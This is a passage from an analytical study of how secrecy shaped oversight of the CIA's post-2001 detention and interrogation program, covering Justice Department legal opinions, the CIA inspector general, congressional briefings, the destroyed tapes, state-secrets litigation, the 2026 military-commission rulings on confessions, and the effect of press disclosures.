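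The CIA supplied the facts for the legal opinions of the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (OLC), which did not verify them. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence found that the agency had misstated Abu Zubaydah's position in al-Qaida and told OLC that his interrogators were certain he was withholding information about planned attacks. The agency's assurances to the Justice Department about his medical care also proved false. It told its staff that interrogation would take "precedence" over treatment, and a bullet wound from his capture got worse. OLC warned that its conclusions might not apply if the facts changed, but the CIA rarely told it when information turned out to be wrong.

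Even these permissive opinions set limits, and interrogators exceeded them. The CIA applied a memorandum about one man to other detainees. Until mid-2004 it routinely used nudity and manipulation of diet, which the Justice Department had not approved. It waterboarded Khalid Shaykh Mohammad, who planned the September 11 attacks, at least 183 times. The CIA concedes that it used the waterboard more often than it had told OLC it would, but points out that the attorney general knew this when he later reaffirmed the technique's legality. Secrecy and false information explain why the lawyers did not object at first, but deference better explains why they did not object once they knew the truth.

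In June 2004, Jack Goldsmith withdrew the general memorandum, which the press had just obtained, but left the approval of the ten techniques in force. By then he had new facts from a review of the program that the CIA's inspector general had finished in May, after more than a year of collecting evidence about how interrogators behaved. The Justice Department was still responsible for legal advice that depended on that behavior, yet Goldsmith told the inspector general in *Memo to Helgerson CIA Re Special Review Counterterrorism Detention and Interrogation Activities* (2004) that the department had only recently had its first opportunity to read the review.

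The CIA temporarily suspended the techniques after the inspector general recommended that it seek an updated legal opinion. It soon resumed them case by case, with OLC approving the interrogation of three detainees. According to a list of documents in the Justice Department's *ACLU v. DOD OLC Combined Torture Documents*, OLC wrote to the CIA about a proposed interrogation on 7 July 2004, less than three weeks after Goldsmith's letter, and on 22 July it asked for more information about certain techniques.

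In May 2005, OLC replaced the remaining 2002 opinion with three new ones, which stayed secret until *Department of Justice Releases Four Office of Legal Counsel Opinions* announced their release under President Obama. POGO describes the new reasoning as narrower, with fewer sweeping claims about presidential power, but the lawyers, who had not written the 2002 opinion, reapproved almost everything. They knew the criticism of the earlier memoranda, and Navy and State Department lawyers had strongly objected to them and the public had read one. This is the best evidence in the legal record against the theory that bad opinions survive because few people read them.

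Lawyers at the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) still depended on the CIA for the facts. In March 2005 the agency sent OLC examples of attacks prevented and terrorists captured. OLC opinions signed in May 2005 and July 2007 relied on these examples to find the CIA's interrogation techniques lawful, partly on the grounds that the techniques had produced "otherwise unavailable intelligence". The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence examined 20 of the CIA's most prominent examples and judged all of them wrong in fundamental respects. In some, the information from detainees had nothing to do with the success. In the others, the CIA already had the information from another source, or the detainee had given it before interrogators used the techniques.

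The CIA defends 11 of the 20 as consistently accurate. It admits imprecision or errors in eight more and concedes that it seriously mischaracterized one, its claim to have helped stop an attack on the US consulate in Karachi. Interrogators had obtained news of continuing plotting, which led the consulate to take further precautions. The CIA had also claimed that it could not have obtained the information any other way, and it calls those claims sincere but "inherently speculative". The dispute over individual plots is hard to resolve from outside, but this last admission is enough to damage the legal opinions, because OLC had treated speculation as fact.

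### The inspector general

The CIA's inspector general, John Helgerson, had wider access than any other official outside the program, but his office learned of the program only after a detainee, Gul Rahman, died at COBALT. By then, the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence found, the CIA had held at least 22 detainees at two sites. When Helgerson's staff began asking questions in 2003, the agency's leaders and senior lawyers admitted that they knew little or nothing about operations at COBALT, and some believed that nobody used the enhanced techniques there. The program's secrecy therefore kept information from people responsible for running it, as well as from outsiders.

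Helgerson's Special Review of May 2004 found serious deficiencies and led to practical changes, including the suspension that summer. It also provoked hostility. James Pavitt, who ran CIA operations, wrote that it should have concluded that the agency's "efforts have thwarted attacks and saved lives", and the general counsel accused Helgerson of giving "an imbalanced and inaccurate" picture. The review also repeated false statements that CIA personnel had made to his staff about how the program operated and how effective it was. The agency later acknowledged that it had failed to correct two factual errors in the review.

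A recommendation that the CIA assess whether each technique worked had little effect. Two senior officers had already concluded in an informal review that a proper assessment would break federal rules on human experimentation, but they still called the program a success. In 2005 the agency asked two outsiders to assess the program as a whole. One called it a "great success" but admitted lacking the necessary expertise and relying heavily on material chosen by the unit in charge. The other found "no objective way" to judge whether it worked. The CIA now agrees that it never did the analysis it should have done.

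Helgerson could recommend discipline but not impose it. After Gul Rahman's death, CIA managers rejected a proposal to punish an officer involved, explaining that headquarters had been "motivated to extract any and all operational information" from Rahman. They also took no action against an officer over the wrongful detention of Khalid al-Masri, a German citizen, because the director believed the agency should expect mistakes in uncertain work. In its reply, the CIA accepts that its leaders erred in holding nobody formally accountable for the management failures behind Rahman's death, and says it should have looked higher than the junior officer at the site. It adds that six accountability proceedings between 2003 and 2012 examined 30 people and sanctioned 16.

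According to the committee, two CIA directors then tried to limit Inspector General Helgerson's work. In 2005 Porter Goss asked him to start no new reviews of the program until he had finished those under way. In 2007 Michael Hayden ordered an inquiry into the inspector general's office, a step the committee called unprecedented. *Findings, Conclusions and Areas of Dispute* (Bennett, Poplin and Bissell, 2014) presents both these charges and the replies to them. The minority described Goss's note as a request to reschedule one review because of limited resources. It argued that Hayden's inquiry arose from a legal disagreement between the inspector general and the CIA's lawyers, and from complaints of bias against officers. Helgerson accepted several of the inquiry's recommendations.

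The minority's strongest evidence is that Helgerson never reported obstruction. The law required him to tell the congressional intelligence committees at once if he could not get information he needed, and he certified full access in four successive reports. For one review, his staff read more than 38,000 pages, conducted over 100 interviews, visited prisons and watched detainees through one-way mirrors. It is therefore hard to argue that secrecy kept the inspector general from learning about the program after 2002. The abuse continued because the managers who received his findings believed in the program and could decide how to respond. An inquiry ordered by the director into the inspector general's office could also discourage future criticism, even if nobody intended that.

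### Doctors, interrogators and other dissenters

The people who ran and staffed the program knew firsthand what was happening, and many of them objected. In early interrogations of Abd al-Rahim al-Nashiri, whom the CIA suspected of planning the bombing of the warship USS Cole, interrogators judged that he was cooperating and opposed further use of the techniques. Headquarters disagreed and sent an untrained officer, who threatened him with a gun and a drill. When a contractor then recommended additional techniques, the CIA's chief interrogator threatened to resign because he feared they would push al-Nashiri "over the edge psychologically". He called the program a "train wreak [sic]" waiting to happen and said he intended to get off the train first.

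Headquarters also overrode interrogators who thought Ramzi bin al-Shibh, another al-Qaida suspect, was cooperating. CIA psychologists recommended less isolation for detainees. Office of Medical Services staff questioned the techniques' safety and effectiveness. An internal record described Khalid Shaykh Mohammad's waterboarding as "a series of near drownings". But some medical staff also treated at least one detainee for swelling so that interrogators could keep him standing and awake.

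Managers sometimes kept objections out of the written record. Jose Rodriguez, the head of CIA counterterrorism operations, told officers at one site to avoid "speculative language as to the legality of given activities" in their cables, as the National Security Archive notes. Other supervisors told staff not to put concerns in writing at all. When Abu Zubaydah once became completely unresponsive on the waterboard, medical staff and lawyers discussed the incident in emails, but it does not appear in the cables. The written record behind the Senate study therefore probably contains fewer objections than people voiced.

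The CIA denies that it was eager to use force. It says its interrogators sometimes refrained from using the techniques when a detainee cooperated, and relied on them less from April 2003. It also says its medical staff's concerns helped end waterboarding, which it last used in March 2003. It notes that employees' complaints prompted many of the inspector general's investigations. VICE News reported one such case, in which an employee told the inspector general that intelligence credited to Khalid Shaykh Mohammad had come from Majid Khan, who was then in a foreign government's custody.

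Dissent inside the program therefore had some effect, but it did not stop the interrogations. The objectors knew more about them than anyone, but they lost because they answered to managers who wanted the interrogations to continue. Secrecy helped those managers by leaving objectors few people to appeal to outside the chain of command. The record only partly supports the theory that dissent fades inside closed groups. Some of the best-documented protests came after months of exposure to the methods, and some of the harshest treatment came first. However, most of the recorded objections concerned safety and results rather than whether the methods were wrong.

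### The FBI's withdrawal

FBI agents were the first to question Abu Zubaydah, in the spring of 2002. He told them that he intended to cooperate and, while in a hospital, gave them information that the CIA later called "important" and "vital". The CIA then adopted a new plan focused on what it thought was his most important secret and temporarily barred the FBI from questioning him. The FBI limited its part in CIA interrogations because of the coercive methods. The CIA later refused FBI Director Robert Mueller's specific requests for access to detainees who had given information about threats inside the United States.

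The FBI and the CIA worked under similar secrecy and the same president, so comparing them comes close to the comparison needed to test the theory of internalization. The FBI held back from coercive interrogation without waiting for public exposure, which suggests that it had internalized the norm more deeply. But it also had more to lose, because its agents testify in court, where a judge may exclude a forced confession and a defense lawyer can ask how they obtained it. Its restraint could therefore reflect compliance to avoid these consequences as well as obedience to an internalized norm.

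The Defense Department also kept its distance. In 2004, one of its officials told the CIA that the government "should not be in the position of causing people to disappear". But the department is a poor example of internalization, because American soldiers were abusing prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq in the same period.

The CIA case supports the same conclusion about access for other agencies as for the cabinet. Secrecy limited the effect of the FBI's withdrawal more than it caused the withdrawal. The agents knew enough to leave, but when they left, the program lost experienced interrogators who disapproved of its methods, and the CIA could carry on without them. Refusing to take part is a weak check when the people who remain can hide what they are doing from everyone else.

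### Inspectors general since 2025

The CIA's inspector general has strong powers on paper. Peter Thomson, then the nominee for the post, wrote that he understood the law to let him question any CIA employee or contractor, anywhere, and read any record he needed (Senate Intelligence Committee, 2025). Access to contractors is important because by 2008 they made up 85 percent of the workforce in the CIA's detention and interrogation group. The CIA director may still stop an investigation to protect vital national security interests, but must explain the decision to the congressional intelligence committees within seven days.

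An inspector general's independence also depends on keeping the job. In January 2025 President Donald Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general across the government. A 2022 law requires the president to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons for each removal, and Trump gave neither. In September 2025 a federal judge, Ana Reyes, ruled that the dismissals had broken the law but refused to reinstate the eight inspectors who had sued, reasoning that the president could give the required notice and dismiss them again.

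The notice requirement can alert Congress to a removal, but on that reasoning it cannot prevent one. Helgerson kept his post through five years of conflict over the interrogation program, and two directors who disliked his work tried to limit or examine his office rather than replace him. An inspector general who made similar findings now would have the same access to the evidence, but less reason to expect to finish the investigation.

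## Congress and the courts

Unlike an inspector general, Congress can refuse to fund a program, forbid a method by statute and question officials under oath. Members can use these powers only if they know what the agency is doing, and for most of the time the CIA program ran, very few of them did.

### What Congress learned from 2001 to 2006

In late 2001 the CIA was fairly candid with the Senate intelligence committee about its new power to detain people. James Pavitt, the head of operations, promised to tell the committee about every person the agency detained. He said the CIA would not torture, but admitted he did not know how he would deal with a prisoner who had hidden a nuclear weapon in the United States. In February 2002 committee staff worried that nobody had done a legal review of the new powers. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, a CIA lawyer told the staff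 that their discussion was "the only peer review" the agency's lawyers had received, and that it had helped clarify what the law allowed.

The CIA stopped being candid with the committee once it held its first prisoner. On 18 April 2002 it told the committee that it had "no current plans to develop a detention facility", although it was already holding Abu Zubaydah in one. In briefings that spring, the CIA praised the expertise of his interrogators but did not mention coercive techniques or its disagreement with the FBI about them. In early August, after the Justice Department had approved the techniques, CIA officials considered briefing the committee on them but did not.

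The CIA first briefed members of Congress on the techniques after interrogators had finished using them on Abu Zubaydah. Congress was in recess for most of August, which explains part of the delay. On 4 September 2002 the CIA briefed the leaders of the House intelligence committee, some of whom questioned whether the techniques would be legal if other countries used them. Two days later a lawyer at the CIA's Counterterrorism Center deleted the sentence about those questions from the agency's draft record of the meeting. Jose Rodriguez, who ran the center, replied "short and sweet" to the edit.

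The CIA briefed the Senate committee's chairman and vice chairman, Bob Graham and Richard Shelby, on 27 September. The only record of the briefing is a one-paragraph CIA memorandum stating that it took place. Graham then asked the CIA to let committee staff visit interrogation sites and interview the interrogators. The CIA refused. Its officials discussed how to "get off the hook on the cheap", and they delayed the next briefing until Graham had left the committee.

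On 4 February 2003, the CIA told Graham's successor, Pat Roberts, that the techniques had yielded information that might have saved American lives. Roberts asked where the prison was, but the agency would not tell him. The CIA's memorandum records that he "gave his assent" to destroying videotapes of interrogations, but Roberts later disputed this. Jane Harman, the senior Democrat on the House committee, wrote to the CIA's general counsel on 10 February 2003 that the methods raised profound policy questions. She asked whether the president had approved them and urged the agency to keep the tapes. Her letter stayed classified until 2008.

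The CIA limited who could attend the briefings as well as what they heard. In the Senate, the chairman and vice chairman could bring only their staff directors, and the agency rejected requests to brief other staff. No transcripts of these leadership briefings exist, and for two of them, in July 2004 and March 2005, the committee has only handwritten notes. According to the 2005 notes, a waterboarded detainee "thinks he's drowning, even though they are breathing". The CIA's internal records described near drownings, but a senator without expert staff or access to those records could not have known that.

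Direct requests rarely succeeded. Members asked for the Justice Department's legal memoranda in May 2004 but did not get even limited access until June 2008, when the CIA no longer held any detainees. The agency told its personnel at Guantánamo Bay not to brief visiting committee members, including Roberts, about a prison it had run there. In July 2004 the CIA did tell the leaders about a new detainee, Janat Gul. A CIA lawyer explained that the "only reason" for telling them was to open a discussion of the agency's need for renewed legal and policy support.

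In February 2005 John D. Rockefeller IV, by then the vice chairman, proposed a full investigation. A CIA official wrote that the agency had planned a detailed briefing to "shut Rockefeller up". On the day of the committee's vote, Inspector General Helgerson briefed several members at Roberts's request. Roberts told Helgerson he already knew how the vote would come out, but wanted the minority "to go away knowing this is in good hands". The committee did not approve the investigation. Roberts had used Helgerson's work, which CIA managers could ignore, as a reason for Congress to do less.

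In October and November 2005, at the direction of Vice President Dick Cheney's office, the CIA briefed several Republican senators outside the intelligence committee, including John McCain, to try to influence a bill on the treatment of detainees. Most members of the committee did not hear about the techniques until 6 September 2006, at a short meeting a few hours before President Bush's public announcement. By then, 117 of the 119 known detainees had entered CIA custody.

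### Whether the leaders agreed

The Senate study concluded that the CIA had "actively avoided or impeded" congressional oversight. The CIA rejected this in its 2013 response, pointing to its many briefings and to the White House's control over who could attend them. Six former CIA directors and deputy directors wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* in December 2014 that the agency had briefed congressional leaders more than 30 times and that none of the leaders had objected. One of the six, Porter Goss, had chaired the House committee in 2002 and attended its first briefing.

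Chambliss and colleagues also disputed the finding. They thought the study was unfair to Michael Hayden because it named him more than 200 times and George Tenet only 62 times, although Tenet ran the CIA when interrogators used the harshest methods. Hayden became director after all but two of the detainees had entered the program, and he was the only director to brief every member of both intelligence committees.

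Some leaders did know about the techniques early, as the agency's defenders say, but how much they knew is harder to establish. Nancy Pelosi said in 2009 that when she was the senior Democrat on the House committee, the CIA described waterboarding as lawful but did not say it had used the technique. Goss remembered a fuller account. The list of briefings that the CIA gave Congress in 2009 does not settle such disputes. Graham checked it against his daily notebooks and found that three of the four briefings listed for him had not happened. He said the agency conceded the error.

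The claim that nobody objected is weaker, because House members questioned the techniques' legality at the first briefing, Harman objected in writing, and Graham and Rockefeller both sought investigations. From September 2006 the objections became more explicit. McCain told a CIA officer that sleep deprivation and waterboarding were torture. When a colleague asked whether McCain was "onboard", the officer answered "not totally". Feinstein wrote that month that she could not understand why the CIA needed the program, and in May 2007 Russ Feingold, Chuck Hagel and Ron Wyden opposed it or expressed deep discomfort in letters to Hayden.

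The Office of Legal Counsel nonetheless used Congress's supposed agreement to justify the techniques. Relying on the CIA's account, it wrote in July 2007 that no member briefed by Hayden had said the program should stop. It inferred that Congress had endorsed the program by passing a related law. This inference helped it conclude that the techniques did not "shock the conscience", a constitutional test for official conduct. Legislators could not easily correct the claim, because their objections and the opinion were classified.

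The White House's limits on who could attend briefings do not explain why the CIA refused to brief Graham, who was already allowed to know, or why it gave inaccurate information to the people it did brief. Udall (2014), in *SSCI Study of the CIA's Detention and Interrogation Program*, told the Senate that Stephen Preston had acknowledged that the committee received inaccurate information. Preston's admission is strong evidence because he had been the CIA's general counsel.

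Congress bears some of the responsibility. Roberts and his allies chose not to support an investigation in 2005. Once the full committees knew about the techniques, though, Congress acted fairly quickly. In February 2008 both chambers passed a bill limiting the CIA to the interrogation methods in the Army's field manual, and Bush vetoed it in March. This fits the theory that organizers protect a program by excluding people who would object. But the Democrats had also taken control of Congress in January 2007, so wider knowledge may not have been the only cause.

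### The destroyed tapes and the making of the study

In 2002 the CIA videotaped interrogations of Abu Zubaydah and Abd al-Rahim al-Nashiri. On 31 October 2005 John Rizzo, a senior CIA lawyer, warned colleagues by email that a commission on detainee abuse proposed by Senator Carl Levin would "surface the tapes' existence". Another lawyer, who had watched the tapes, replied that the sooner the agency resolved the matter the better. The Senate rejected Levin's commission on 8 November, and the CIA destroyed the tapes the next day. Rodriguez, who gave the order, has said that he wanted to protect the officers who appeared on them. The emails show that colleagues also feared an investigation. They are some of the most direct evidence that the risk of exposure affected how CIA officials behaved.

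The *New York Times* revealed the destruction of the tapes in December 2007. At a hearing that month, Hayden defended the destruction partly by saying that Congress had never asked for the tapes. Feinstein pointed out that the committee had not known they existed, which is the difficulty with deep secrets that Pozen describes. Hayden instead offered the committee the CIA's cables about the same interrogations, calling them a "more than adequate representation" of the tapes. Staff who read the cables found accounts of brutal, around-the-clock questioning, and their summary persuaded the committee to begin the full study in March 2009. Destroying the tapes therefore led to a much larger investigation than officials had feared. Federal prosecutors closed their inquiry into the destruction in 2010 without bringing charges.

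The CIA controlled the conditions in which the committee's staff worked. It insisted that they work in a building it leased, and it paid contractors to screen every page before the staff saw it. Chambliss and colleagues complained that the study had cost taxpayers more than $40 million. Udall said that millions of dollars went to the screening, in which contractors read each of the six million pages several times. Twice in 2010, the CIA also removed documents from the committee's database, nearly 1,000 in all, and said that the White House had directed it to do so.

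The remaining documents included drafts of an internal CIA study known as the Panetta Review. Leon Panetta, who became director in 2009, had set up a group to examine the same records. According to Udall, who had read part of its work, the group found that the CIA had repeatedly given Congress, the president and the public inaccurate information about how well the techniques worked. It also found that the agency had often tortured detainees before trying anything else. In its official response in 2013, the CIA defended many of the claims the review had rejected. John Brennan, the director by then, described the review as incomplete drafts and refused to give the committee a full copy.

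Committee staff, remembering that the CIA had destroyed interrogation tapes, took a printed portion of the CIA's internal review from the leased building to the Senate. In January 2014 CIA personnel searched the committee's computers to find out how the staff had obtained the review, although the agency had agreed that those computers were off limits. The CIA then asked the Justice Department to consider prosecuting the staff. Its own inspector general found no basis for that request and concluded that CIA employees had improperly accessed the computers and shown a "lack of candor" about it. Chambliss and colleagues referred to alleged misconduct on both sides. A later CIA review board, led by former senator Evan Bayh, recommended no punishment for the employees.

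The executive branch also decided how much of the study the public could read. Its first redacted version, delivered in August 2014, removed so much that Feinstein said it no longer supported the committee's findings. Udall counted more than 400 disagreements over redactions, which negotiators reduced to a few over four months. The government finally blacked out 7 percent of the summary. Reid (2014), in *CIA Oversight Report*, told the Senate that nobody outside the two intelligence committees could investigate the agency. Journalists had also uncovered information about it, but no outsider had comparable access to its documents. Even the Senate committee needed nearly six years for its study, and the CIA controlled much of its access to the documents.

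### State secrets in American courts

Some CIA officers meant to keep their prisoners away from judges permanently. One interrogator told a prisoner that no court would ever hear his case, because the world must never learn how the interrogator had treated him. After the US Supreme Court agreed to decide in *Rasul v. Bush* whether prisoners at Guantánamo could challenge their detention, the CIA moved its own prisoners from the base to other sites.

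Former detainees who sued faced the state secrets privilege. To claim it, the head of a department must personally consider the evidence and assert that disclosure would harm national security. If a judge finds a reasonable danger of such harm, the judge must exclude the evidence, no matter how much the other side needs it. The judge must dismiss the whole case if the parties cannot litigate it without the secret.

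The state secrets privilege ended the suit of Khalid al-Masri, a German citizen whom the CIA wrongly detained. He had sued Tenet and several companies over his abduction in Macedonia and imprisonment in Afghanistan. In *El-Masri v. United States* (2007), a federal appeals court held that he could not prove his case, and the defendants could not answer it, without evidence of how the CIA organized and staffed its operations. The court found that President Bush's public acknowledgment of the program did not change this. In March 2006, two months before a trial judge dismissed the suit, the CIA had told Senate staff that al-Masri had connections to al-Qaida. The CIA's inspector general later found that the officers who questioned him had "quickly concluded that he was not a terrorist".

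Five other men sued Jeppesen Dataplan, a Boeing subsidiary, for helping to plan the flights that carried them to secret prisons. They argued that public evidence was enough to prove their claims. In *Mohamed v. Jeppesen Dataplan* (2010), an appeals court voted six to five to dismiss the case because, even if the men relied on public evidence, the company's defense would risk exposing secrets. The Obama administration had ended the program but kept the previous administration's claim of privilege in the case.

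In *United States v. Zubaydah* (2022), Abu Zubaydah wanted testimony from the two psychologists who had designed the techniques, for use in a Polish criminal investigation. The Supreme Court let the government refuse to confirm whether the CIA had held him in Poland, although a former Polish president had publicly discussed the site. The majority reasoned that confirmation by the psychologists, as CIA contractors, would amount to confirmation by the CIA and could make foreign intelligence services less willing to trust it. Justice Elena Kagan agreed that the location could stay secret but would have let the psychologists testify about his treatment. Justice Neil Gorsuch, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, would have rejected the claim of privilege altogether. He suspected that the government wanted to avoid embarrassment.

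The majority's concern about allies has some basis, since host governments did close CIA prisons after press reports. It is less convincing as a reason to end a case about what interrogators did to a prisoner, because a court could often examine that without identifying the country. Gorsuch's suspicion is also hard to test, because the privilege keeps much of the relevant evidence out of court.

### The European rulings and the psychologists' settlement

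The European Court of Human Rights ruled on many of the same events. On 13 December 2012, the day the Senate committee approved its study, the court found in *El-Masri v. Macedonia* that al-Masri's account was true beyond reasonable doubt. It held Macedonia responsible for his torture by a CIA team at Skopje airport and ordered the country to pay him €60,000. In 2014 the court ruled that Poland had helped the CIA hold Abu Zubaydah and al-Nashiri, and in 2018 it made similar findings against Lithuania and Romania.

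Without access to the CIA's unreleased files, the court relied on flight records, reports by European investigators and the Red Cross, released American documents and expert testimony. When Poland refused to produce evidence, the judges drew inferences against it. The comparison is limited because the court has no jurisdiction over the United States, so it never had to decide whether to order the CIA to disclose secrets. But its rulings show that judges could establish the main facts without them.

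European governments have also used secrecy to block cases. Italian courts convicted more than 20 Americans in their absence for abducting the cleric Abu Omar in Milan in 2003, but Italy's government invoked state secrecy to protect its own intelligence officials. In *Nasr and Ghali v. Italy* (2016), the European Court of Human Rights held that the secrecy claim had let the officials escape responsibility. The main difference from the American cases is that an international court could review the claim.

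One American suit, *Salim v. Mitchell*, did get close to trial. Two former prisoners and the family of Gul Rahman, who had died at COBALT, sued the two psychologists in 2015. By then the Senate study had made much of the evidence public. The government used the state secrets privilege to block some testimony but did not ask the judge to dismiss the case. The parties settled on confidential terms in August 2017, a few weeks before the trial was due to begin. The psychologists acknowledged working with the CIA on a coercive interrogation program but denied responsibility for the abuse of these three men.

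The settlement supports the view that publication made accountability possible, although it produced no ruling on whether the techniques were torture. The financial consequences for the defendants are also unclear, because the CIA had paid the psychologists' company $81 million and had agreed in 2007 to cover legal liability arising from the program. Such a promise weakens deterrence even when victims reach court, because defendants expect someone else to pay.

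### The military commissions in 2026

At Guantánamo the United States itself needs evidence, because it is prosecuting former CIA prisoners before military commissions, which are special courts for foreign terrorism suspects. In 2007, after the prisoners arrived from CIA sites, FBI agents questioned them again, hoping to get confessions untainted by the CIA's treatment. Defense lawyers needed details of that treatment to argue that the new confessions were also involuntary, and they and the prosecutors spent years fighting over access to witnesses and documents.

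According to the Military Commissions Trial Judiciary's *Mr. Mohammad's Motion to Suppress Letterhead Memorandum Statements* (2026), a judge excluded the FBI statements in August 2018 because the government's proposed secrecy order would have prevented the defense from investigating properly. The commission suspended that ruling in April 2019 to first hear evidence on whether the defendants had spoken voluntarily. The hearings began that September.

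The government has since lost all the rulings on these confessions. According to Lawdragon's *Sept. 11 Judge Suppresses Final FBI Confession* (2026), prosecutors can no longer use the statements of al-Nashiri and four men accused over the September 11 attacks. The last ruling, on Walid bin Attash, came on 7 October 2026. In August, the judge, Michael Schrama, excluded Khalid Shaykh Mohammad's statements, noting that the FBI had questioned Mohammad inside a former CIA prison at Guantánamo. Lawdragon's *Judge Cites Extraordinary Abuse in Suppressing Alleged 9/11 Mastermind's Confession* (2026) reports that Schrama found Mohammad's interviews "did not represent a genuine break from his past treatment". The agents had told the men that they did not have to take part, but had not told them that their statements to the CIA could never be used against them.

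Schrama decided these questions on the basis of voluntariness and did not rule that the CIA had committed torture. His predecessor, Matthew McCall, used the word "torture" in 2025 when he excluded the statements of Ammar al-Baluchi, and the government's appeal of that ruling is pending. Prosecutors did not appeal the ruling on Mohammad because they hoped to keep a trial date of June 2028. They still have other evidence, including intercepted calls and secret recordings, which the defense will also challenge.

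A guilty plea would have avoided a trial, but *Supreme Court rejects effort to revive Khalid Sheikh Mohammed plea deal* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the secretary of defense withdrew from plea agreements with three of the men in 2024 and that the Supreme Court declined to revive Mohammad's in October 2026. The penalty is also unsettled, as *Guantanamo Dispatches* (Rosenberg, 2026) reported in December that a federal appeals court had revived the possibility of a trial without the death penalty. Al-Nashiri may not stand trial at all. A forensic psychiatrist testifying for the defense gave the opinion that the CIA's torture had left him unfit, according to *Defense Psychiatrist Calls USS Cole Defendant Unfit for Trial* (Rosenberg, 2026).

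The contrast with the civil suits comes largely from the effect of withholding evidence. It can end a former prisoner's suit in the government's favor, but in a prosecution it can prevent the government from using a confession, so prosecutors have a reason to disclose more. The commissions have therefore examined the program more closely than American civil courts have, but only for the few prisoners whom the government wants to convict, and about 20 years after the events, too late to restrain the interrogators.

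### Notice to Congress since 2010

Congress tightened its notice rules in the Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2010, which became law in October 2010. The president must now notify the intelligence committees in writing of covert actions and significant changes to them, and must give the committees information about the legal basis. A president who notifies only the Gang of Eight must give those leaders written reasons, tell the other committee members that a restricted notice exists, and give them a general description of it. After 180 days, the president must either give all committee members access or send the leaders a new explanation for continuing the restriction. The president must also keep a record of which members received each notice and when.

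In Pozen's terms, these rules make a deep secret shallower. A member who knows that a restricted notice exists can at least ask about it, and the written records should prevent disputes like the one over Graham's briefings. But the president still decides when circumstances are extraordinary and can renew the restriction indefinitely. The general description can be vague. The law sets no penalty for failing to give notice and does not entitle the leaders to bring expert staff.

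The right to know the legal basis has also proved weaker in practice than it appears. The Obama administration withheld Justice Department opinions on killing American citizens abroad from the intelligence committees until February 2013, more than a year after a drone strike killed one, Anwar al-Awlaki. It let members read the opinions just before the Senate's hearing on Brennan's nomination to lead the CIA, when senators could use their votes on his confirmation as leverage.

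The rules might not have exposed the CIA's interrogation methods in 2002 either. The Senate committee already knew that the president had authorized detention, and no presidential document specifically authorized the techniques. The 180-day limit would have applied only if the president had treated the techniques as a significant change to the original covert action and notified the Gang of Eight. Under the 2010 law, presidents must consider factors such as the risk of death, an expansion of authority and likely damage to foreign relations when deciding whether a change is significant. Waterboarding prisoners at a secret site abroad should have qualified, but the White House would still have made that decision, and it was already keeping the details from the secretary of state.

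## What changed when parts of the program became public

If secrecy made the CIA program possible, the program should have shrunk as outsiders learned about it. They learned in stages, from newspaper stories in 2002 to the Senate summary in 2014, so we can compare the program before and after each disclosure. The comparison is rough, because reporters learned more as more officials became uneasy, and judges and legislators were acting in the same years.

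### The stories of 2002 and 2003

Newspapers reported a surprising amount about the program before anyone reacted. In April 2002, a few weeks after Abu Zubaydah's capture, the *New York Times* reported that he was undergoing sleep deprivation and psychological techniques meant to frighten him. On 26 December the *Washington Post* ran a front-page story in which one official said that Americans sent prisoners to other countries so that those countries could beat them. In March 2003 officials acknowledged to the *Times* that interrogators had withheld pain medication from injured prisoners.

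The sociologist Lisa Stampnitzky (2020) traced these reports in *Truth and consequences* and found that even the *Post* story had little effect. The interrogations did not slow down. According to the Senate Intelligence Committee's study (2014), the program was most active in early 2003, and interrogators used the techniques on 17 of the 39 detainees between January and August of that year.

Stampnitzky explains the lack of reaction by distinguishing exposure from revelation. Exposure is the release of information, while revelation is a collective recognition that something new has become public. Exposure leads to revelation only if people interpret the information as new, and officials can contest that interpretation. In 2002 and 2003, officials admitted to particular methods but denied that these were torture. One told the *Times* that Americans did not beat people with rubber hoses. Commentators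 debated whether to torture a hypothetical prisoner who knew where a time bomb was, and generally assumed that the torture would be controlled and would work. The lawyer Alan Dershowitz proposed that the government introduce torture warrants. Readers who had followed that debate could take reports of real sleep deprivation as signs of firmness.

This complicates the simple model in which an official considers how likely exposure is and how much harm it would do them. If nobody treats an exposure as a revelation, it does the official very little harm, so even a high chance of it deters nobody.

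The weakness of Stampnitzky's argument is that her main evidence of a revelation is the public reaction that the revelation is supposed to explain. She does not claim a universal law, and her distinction still helps describe the case. But the early stories she quotes are mostly about sleep deprivation, awkward postures and transfers abroad. They do not describe near drownings or a man who died chained to a concrete floor, so readers in 2002 also had less to react to.

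### Abu Ghraib and the leaked memorandum

In late April 2004 CBS broadcast photographs of American soldiers abusing prisoners at Abu Ghraib, a military prison in Iraq. According to the Levin Center, President Bush said on 7 May that he was "sorry for the humiliation suffered by the Iraqi prisoners". The same day, Donald Rumsfeld testified to the Senate Armed Services Committee, which began a five-year inquiry into military detention. In June the press obtained the Office of Legal Counsel's 2002 memorandum on the torture statute, and the office withdrew it that month.

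Stampnitzky argues that the Abu Ghraib photographs caused a scandal because they showed soldiers grinning as they humiliated people, which nobody could reconcile with the promise of careful, professional interrogation. She doubts that the scandal arose only because photographs are harder to deny than text. In May 2003, a British soldier left film at a photo shop, and the pictures appeared to show the torture of an Iraqi prisoner, but no comparable scandal followed. The administration used the contrast between the soldiers' behavior and professional interrogation to defend itself. It condemned the soldiers, declassified some of its legal memoranda and continued to present harsh interrogation by trained staff as legitimate.

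The effect on the CIA is harder to isolate. The photographs prompted an American ambassador in a country with a CIA prison to ask about the agency's methods. The CIA suspended its techniques that summer, but on its inspector general's recommendation. The number of new prisoners fell from 53 in 2003 to four in 2005. Most of that drop came before the *Post* described the network of prisons in November 2005, so the story cannot have caused it. The CIA had already stopped waterboarding in March 2003, more than a year before the Abu Ghraib scandal.

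### The secret prisons and the Detainee Treatment Act

*CIA Holds Terror Suspects in Secret Prisons* (Priest, 2005), published in the *Washington Post* on 2 November 2005, reported that the CIA's prison system had at various times included sites in eight countries, among them Thailand, Afghanistan and several democracies in Eastern Europe. It also described a growing debate inside the agency about whether the system was legal and moral. The disclosure was therefore partly a result of existing disagreement within the CIA.

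The CIA reacted within weeks. On 5 December, Ross and Esposito (2005) reported for ABC News, in *Top Al Qaeda Figures Held in Secret CIA Prisons*, that the agency had shut two prisons in Eastern Europe and moved 11 prisoners to a new site in North Africa, citing current and former CIA officers who spoke anonymously. The Rendition Project's *The Evolution of CIA Torture* reports that, throughout the program, the agency often closed prisons at very short notice and moved the prisoners when exposure threatened. This fits the account in which norm violators choose secrecy.

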